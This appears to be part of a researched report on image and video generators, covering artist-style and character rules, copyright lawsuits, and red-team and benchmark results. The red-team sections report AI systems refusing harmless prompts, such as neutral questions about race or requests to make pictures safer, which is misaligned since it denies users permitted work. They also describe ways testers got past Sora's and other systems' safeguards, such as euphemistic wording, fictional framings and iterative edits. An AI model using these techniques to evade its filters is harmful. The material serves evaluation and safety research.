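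Users can avoid name-based rules by uploading a picture instead of naming the artist. In 4o image generation, for example, a user could upload an illustrator's drawing and ask for a harbour "like this". To apply its rule on living artists, the system would have to identify who made the drawing, but also allow the request if the illustrator had uploaded it herself.

### Characters in Sora 2 and the Disney licence

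When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it required consent to depict living people but let users generate characters unless the owner opted out. Videos of well-known cartoon characters spread immediately. On 3 October, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI would give rightsholders more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in for people's likenesses. He also warned that some videos that shouldn't get through still would.

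Like the opt-out for public figures, this one left owners to find the uses they objected to, which is much easier for a large studio than for the author of a webcomic. An opt-in is also more practical for characters than for styles, because a style may have dozens of practitioners and no owner who can sign a contract.

Disney signed such a contract in December 2025. It agreed to let Sora users generate more than 200 of its characters for three years, and planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. The arrangement collapsed when OpenAI decided to close Sora in March 2026, so it is unclear whether fans and owners would have been content with it.

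Disney was already suing Midjourney when it made that deal. It evidently objected to unlicensed use of its characters, not to fans generating pictures of them.

### The court cases

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025, and the court later combined their case with one from Warner Bros. The studios object to both the use of their films in training and the pictures of their characters. Copyright law distinguishes between infringing directly and contributing to somebody else's infringement. That distinction is hard to apply to an image generator, because the user asks for the character and the company's model draws it.

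In July 2026, Midjourney asked the judge to reject the claim of contributory infringement, a ruling that would narrow the case without ending it. It relied on *Cox*, a Supreme Court decision from March that limited internet service providers' liability for their customers' copying. The studios replied that Midjourney had misread the decision, which in their view still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The comparison with internet service providers seems strained, because they carry files that others have made, while Midjourney produces the pictures itself.

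On 29 September, a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must hand over all the image and video data used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the material includes captions, and that a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The captions may show how directly Midjourney taught its models the studios' characters, because a generator learns what "Darth Vader" looks like from pictures labelled with that name. The motion about contributory infringement was still undecided in mid-October.

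Midjourney has demanded that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. disclose how they use AI internally, according to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026). Evidence that the studios rely on similar tools could make them look inconsistent, but it wouldn't establish that Midjourney's own copying was lawful.

Individual artists have waited longer for a decision. Illustrators brought the first copyright class action against image-generation companies, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which also names Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. The hearing on whether they can sue as a class and whether the case needs a trial will take place on 29 September 2027, when the generators at issue will be several generations old. Judge William Orrick postponed it to that date in September 2026 at the artists' request, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*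 (2026).

Getty Images, a large picture library, sued Stability AI in Britain, accusing it of training Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Getty dropped this central claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The judgment therefore didn't decide that claim, which left Getty's argument that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the country.

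Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025. DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights* (2025) quotes her finding that Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)". According to Hogan Lovells, she reasoned that an intangible object can count as a copy, but only if it contained the work at some point, so using copies to make the model wasn't enough. She found Stability liable for very limited trade mark infringement because some generated pictures carried Getty's watermark.

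Simple arithmetic supports her for most pictures. An early Stable Diffusion file is about 4 gigabytes, and Stability trained the model on more than 2.3 billion pictures, which leaves less than two bytes for each. But a model doesn't divide its capacity equally, and it can retain far more detail about a character who appears in thousands of training pictures than about a single photograph. A week after the Getty judgment, a court in Munich ruled that one of OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics it had memorised. OpenAI said it intended to appeal, according to Mills & Reeve.

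Getty's own appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy". The judge who allowed it thought the question could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software generally. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty has also refiled its American case in California, where it can pursue the training claim it had to drop in London.

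These lawsuits are unlikely to give artists control over style itself. Getty's UK case depended on what a model contains, and the studios' case is largely about characters. A ruling against training on unlicensed pictures would help illustrators mainly by giving them a right to refuse or charge for the use of their work.

### Borrowing and payment

OpenAI's appeal to artistic tradition is historically accurate. Painters learned by copying their teachers, and illustrators still build careers on styles they took from others. A rule against imitation would also affect users who aren't trying to replace an artist, such as a parent who wants a birthday card that looks like a favourite picture book.

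The comparison with human imitators is weaker on scale. A person needs years to learn another artist's style and usually changes it along the way, which limits how many imitators an artist has to compete with. A generator offers the style to millions of people at once, at almost no cost, and may have been trained on the artist's own pictures. Refusing only prompts that name the artist addresses part of this complaint, because users can no longer steer the output with the artist's name, but it doesn't address any use of the artist's pictures in training.

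Licensing training data addresses the training itself, and developers already license some. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on both publicly available and licensed pictures, and worked with the stock library Shutterstock on data for Sora. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, argues that "robust" markets for training licences exist. If so, a company that trains without paying deprives creators of income they could have earned.

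Developers can object that this is circular, since a missed licence fee is a loss only if the law required a licence. Two federal judges in California took that view in 2025 in *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which concerned training language models on books. The Copyright Alliance urges the New York court not to rely on either ruling. Still, the existence of a market rebuts the practical claim that permission is impossible to obtain.

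A licence doesn't guarantee that the artist agreed, because the image library that signs it may hold the rights to thousands of people's work. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, raises the question of fair treatment for artists in connection with a display agreement that Getty announced in June 2026. The agreement presumably lets OpenAI show Getty's pictures but not train on them.

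Training on licensed data also wouldn't make imitation impossible. A stock library may contain work by other people in the same style, and users can still upload an example. A developer that wants to treat artists well would need to pay for the pictures it trains on and also refuse requests to imitate a named artist who has declined to license their work.

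## What red teams and independent testers found

Developers design and grade the tests behind their own pass rates. Red teams and independent testers look for what those tests leave out. Red teams try to make a system break its rules. Independent testers run benchmarks, giving several companies' systems the same prompts and comparing the results.

### From hand-made attacks to automated tests

Every test of an image or video generator needs prompts, a record of whether the system refused, and a judgement of anything it generated. People can write the prompts one at a time, or a language model can write thousands. Prompts prepared in advance cover only failures somebody has already imagined, whereas a person writing prompts during the test can notice that a result came close to breaking a rule and adjust the next request.

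From September to December 2024, testers in nine countries tried to break the first Sora's rules and examined more than 15,000 generations, according to OpenAI. They found that harmless wording could produce forbidden content, because the model generated what a metaphor or suggestive description only implied. Medical, fantasy and science-fiction settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added further protections.

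The testers also used Sora's editing tools. After many attempts, they picked the most worrying video and edited it further, which led to forbidden content that no single prompt had produced. A fixed list of separate prompts can't reveal this weakness, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Testers could also turn some harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deepfake videos. OpenAI used the findings to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds.

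Developers turn such attacks into automated tests so they can repeat them easily. For the first Sora, OpenAI built its test from red-team prompts, requests from early users and prompts written by GPT-4. The GPT-4 prompts filled gaps where real examples were scarce, such as suggestive videos that nobody had asked for. OpenAI also used red-team prompts to build its test of Sora 2's filters. Once the resulting videos have been graded, a developer can run each new version of its filters on them without asking anyone to attack the system again.

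This kind of automated test gradually becomes outdated, because filters improve against known attacks while people invent new ones. Retraining can also invalidate a result. *Modal Aphasia* trained a small model to refuse a harmless stand-in for forbidden content, then repeated the training with different random starting points. Refusal rates varied considerably between runs. A developer who didn't know an unusual name for the concept also couldn't have tested prompts that used it.

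### Pictures that are harmful because of their use

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests requests for pictures that do harm through what they enable, such as forged records, fake app screens and diagrams that make a dangerous procedure easier to follow. Most older benchmarks focus on requests for nudity, gore or hate. Language models drafted 750 requests. Human reviewers checked those that passed automated screening, and the researchers kept the 669 that at least four of five reviewers accepted.

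They sent the requests to eleven generators from five developers, most of them current or recent. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, but its pictures also scored highest for carrying out the harmful request, at 4.93 out of 5. The pictures scored lower for how usable they would be, at 4.20 for GPT Image 2 and 3.46 for the weakest model, Wan 2.7 Image. Fake evidence was the least usable type, averaging 3.57, so a forged document often had the right contents but wasn't fully convincing.

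Zhu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between a generator's ability and the harm in its pictures. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because they measured ability by how closely a picture matched its prompt and used only prompts for harmful pictures. A close match was therefore almost bound to score as harmful. The absolute scores are more worrying, because they show that current generators rarely fail at these tasks through lack of skill.

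Existing filters did little to make up for the missing refusals. On 500 of the harmful pictures, five dedicated filters caught between 1.6% and 44.0% when they saw only the picture. The lowest figure was for LlavaGuard, which had caught over 90% of unsafe pictures in its creators' own test. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% with a general written policy, and 90.8% when the researchers split the judgement into separate questions about what the picture contained, whether that was harmful and whether the presentation helped somebody use it. Neither version flagged any of 200 harmless pictures of the same kinds, though with a sample that small the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 1.5%. The improvement came from changing the questions put to the same model, so this language-model technique does carry over to images.

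### Edits of uploaded pictures

An editing system has to judge a picture and an instruction together. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested which matters more by pairing 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions, making 5,940 pairs. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three asked the system to hide sensitive content or make the picture safer, and three had a harmful purpose. The table shows the share of pairs that two of the systems blocked.

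| Instruction and picture | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral edit of a safe picture | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Neutral edit of an unsafe picture | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Making an unsafe picture safer | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Harmful edit of a safe picture | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Harmful edit of an unsafe picture | 87.3% | 81.7% |

When the instruction was harmful, the picture made almost no difference to whether the request was blocked. Some decisions may have depended on single words, since GPT Image 1 mini blocked every request with one harmful instruction but allowed 33% of requests with another that had the same risk score. Alibaba's Qwen editor blocked only 7.2% of harmful edits when used through Alibaba's own service, and the openly released model behind it blocked none when the researchers ran it themselves.

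The clearest mistake is in the table's third row, where both systems blocked a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe picture safer, which no sensible rule would forbid. The second row is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues count a block there as a success but acknowledge that this is debatable. OpenAI's Model Spec would often allow an edit such as brightening a violent photograph, since it adds nothing disallowed.

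The labels raise a similar problem, because the researchers took their categories from OpenAI's 2022 content policy, which covered pictures of politicians and protests. GPT Image 1 mini allowed 70.4% of all edits to "unsafe" political pictures, but OpenAI has since relaxed its rules on public figures, so many of those edits may have been fine. Sexual content is a better test because the rules have changed less. In that category, the same system allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures and 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. It can evidently take the picture into account when it has a good classifier for the subject.

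### Video generators

In *VMDT*, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave seven video generators 780 prompts in 13 risk categories. GPT-4o classified each clip as harmful or not, based on ten of its frames.

| Generator | Prompts not refused | Prompts that led to harmful video |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Reel | 37% | 10% |
| Luma | 75% | 17% |
| Pika | 97% | 40% |
| VideoCrafter2 (open) | 100% | 24% |
| Three other open models | 100% | 33–36% |

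VideoCrafter2 refused nothing and still produced less harmful video than Pika, probably because it was worse at making what people asked for. A low rate of harm can therefore disappear when the developer releases a more capable model. If both columns are shares of all prompts, about 27% of the prompts that Nova Reel accepted led to harmful video, much like VideoCrafter2's 24%. Nova Reel's advantage would then come from refusals and not from a safer generator. (Amazon makes Nova Reel, and two of the paper's authors work there.)

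Newer video generators also accept pictures, sound and existing clips, which gives users more ways to combine harmless material into something harmful. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tested five models that start from a picture and found a trade-off between video quality and safety. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used 11,024 requests that mixed different kinds of input, including 1,450 in which each input was harmless alone. Seedance 2.0, a hosted service with commercial safeguards, produced the intended harm for 34.0% of them. Three open models did so for between 73.2% and 91.7% of the requests the researchers could test on them. The requests were deliberate attacks, so the rates don't describe ordinary use, but they show that a hosted service's safeguards can still let many attacks through.

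### False news footage from Sora 2

In *OpenAI’s Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested Sora 2 for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. On 14 October 2025, two analysts took 20 false claims that had recently spread, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora's rules barred depictions of them. They asked Sora for a video of each claim and reworded the request up to twice if it declined.

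Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 false claims (80%), 11 of them (55%) on the first attempt. The 16 included all five claims that came from Russian influence operations. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with an anchor reading out the false claim. Because only 20 claims were tested, the true overall rate for similar claims could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The first-attempt rate is a better guide to what a casual user would have got, and the overall rate is a better guide for someone willing to try a few times.

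NewsGuard didn't ask for harmless news-style videos, so its test can't show whether Sora's four refusals were well targeted or just reflected caution about vaccines and violence. It is also unclear what Sora should have done. A film-maker may need a fictional news broadcast, and a filter can recognise a false one only with accurate information, which is hard to get for events of the past fortnight. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the rule against misleading others and to the marks of origin on Sora's videos. But NewsGuard found three Sora videos of police supposedly detaining protesters that drew millions of views with the watermark still showing, and many viewers apparently believed them.

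Sora has since closed, so these results are history. They don't show how current video generators would respond to the same claims.

### Whether safer systems refuse more

*OVERT* is the main test of over-refusal, which means declining requests that the rules allow. Its researchers used a language model to turn harmless requests that chatbots tend to wrongly refuse into requests for pictures, and to write others from scratch. This produced 4,600 prompts. They tested systems on a sample of 1,800 of these, along with 1,785 harmful prompts. All the systems tested are now old, and OpenAI has retired one of them, DALL·E 3.

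| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.898 between refusing harmless prompts and responding safely to harmful ones, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and note that chatbots show the same pattern. But each point they compared appears to be one system's result on one group of topics, so some of the correlation would come from topics such as sex, which make most systems cautious about harmless and harmful prompts alike. Using only the five systems' overall averages in the table, the correlation falls to 0.7, and five systems are too few to establish much.

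DALL·E 3 through the API is an exception in the table. It responded safely to more harmful prompts and refused fewer harmless ones than either Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro. A system that is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones can make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

More recent results support this. Google's Nano Banana 2 refused only 2.99% of the harmful requests in *FVH-Bench*, but it returned no picture for 21.2% of Dai and colleagues' scene descriptions. The share was 44.0% for prompts about race. Some of the prompts it declined were neutral, such as one about the social environment for women in Bangladesh. GPT Image 2 refused more of the harmful requests (5.38%) but returned no picture for only 0.3% of Dai and colleagues' prompts. The comparison is rough because the two tests used very different prompts, and a missing picture can have a technical cause. Still, Nano Banana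 2's caution seems to have been directed at sensitive subjects rather than harmful uses.

So the trade-off resembles the one in chatbots and can be reduced in a similar way, by judging the likely result instead of reacting to the topic. It is harder to measure for images, because a harmless prompt can produce a harmful image. In *OVERT*, AI judges found harmful content in the responses to between 5.4% and 10.8% of the supposedly harmless prompts, depending on the system. If the judges were right, some of the refusals counted as mistakes were justified.

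### How far to trust the graders

Most of these tests use AI models as graders, because people are slow and expensive and the work can distress them. The graders' reliability varies widely. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu and colleagues had three AI judges score each picture. The judges' average scores had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 with human ratings of 300 pictures. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, three AI judges agreed unanimously on only 62.29% of outputs and sometimes missed harm that arose from sound and picture together. Jiang and colleagues therefore had all 32,592 outputs labelled by three trained experts, who agreed unanimously on 96.26%.

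Video graders are least reliable when they are given too little of the clip. In *VMDT*, GPT-4o graded videos from ten still frames and agreed with people 86% of the time, but the benchmark includes risks such as flashing lights that can trigger seizures, and ten frames can't show how fast a light flashes. *AssurAI* (2025), a Korean test, graded Google's Veo 2 on one frame per video, using two small AI judges and no comparison with human ratings.

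Even a good grader can be useless for measuring rare failures. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful pictures and 5% of harmless ones. If 400 of 1,000 pictures are harmful, it flags 360 + 30 = 390, which is close to the true number. If only 10 are harmful, it flags about 9 + 50 = 59, nearly six times the true number. Such a grader could distinguish Pika from Nova Reel but couldn't show which of two systems with failure rates near 1% was safer.

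Experts may agree closely about harm even when the wider public doesn't. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people, divided almost evenly among 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Between 20 and 30 people rated each of 1,000 pictures together with its prompt. Their agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jiang and colleagues' experts scored 0.933 on a similar scale, but much of that consistency probably came from shared training and a narrower question. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues had also chosen pictures that earlier raters disagreed about, so agreement on typical pictures would be higher.

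The differences between groups were real but small. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen white rater, where 50% would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the chance was 55%. Most disagreement was therefore within groups, and a developer can't settle it by consulting one representative of each.

Small differences between raters still matter when a panel of five decides whether a picture is safe. In simulations using 450 pictures chosen to study bias, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 for bias that panels drawn from everyone else passed. Raters trained in safety policy also missed a much larger share of the bias that the diverse raters saw than of the sexual or violent content. Some of these misses may come from a missing rule in the policy rather than a grading error, because policy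 raters judge whether a picture breaks a rule, while the diverse raters judged whether it was harmful.

Telling a small AI judge model to answer as a member of a particular group raised the correlation between its ratings and that group's from about 0.02 to 0.23, which is still too low to replace asking people. Rastogi and colleagues expect that larger models could do better.

Urman and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 mainly refused prompts about politics, and refused more often when the prompt named a non-Western place. A benchmark with only American settings would not have shown this regional difference.

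### Why developers' and outsiders' figures disagree

OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the pictures in its tests of Images 2.0 both broke its rules and got past its filters. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT Image 2, presumably the same generator, complied with about 95% of harmful requests. Both figures can be accurate because OpenAI counted violations of its own policy, while the researchers counted pictures that could serve a harmful purpose, some of which the policy may allow. OpenAI's test also included many prompts that led to harmless pictures, whereas every prompt in the researchers' *FVH-Bench* described a harmful one in detail.

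Developers often report the share of unsafe pictures that their filters catch, while outsiders report the share of prompts that yield an unsafe picture despite the filters. If a generator draws something unsafe for 20% of prompts and the filters catch 95% of those pictures, the developer can report 95% and an outsider 1%. Outsiders usually can't calculate the developer's figure because they can't see the pictures that the filters withheld.

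Yang and colleagues report that Gemini blocked 14.0% of benign edits in their main test but only 3.6% in a second test with everyday photographs. They attribute the gap to the risky themes in the main test. But the 14.0% figure combines edits to safe pictures with attempts to make unsafe pictures safer, and the second test had no unsafe pictures. If we count only edits to safe pictures, Gemini blocked 10.9% in the main test and 3.6% in the second, so their explanation still holds but the effect is smaller.

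The date of a test also matters, because a company can change a hosted system without telling anyone. On 10 October 2025, Rubinson and Chomnalez got Sora to make videos resembling Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by describing him instead of naming him. When they tried the same prompt on several accounts on 15 and 16 October, Sora blocked it each time.
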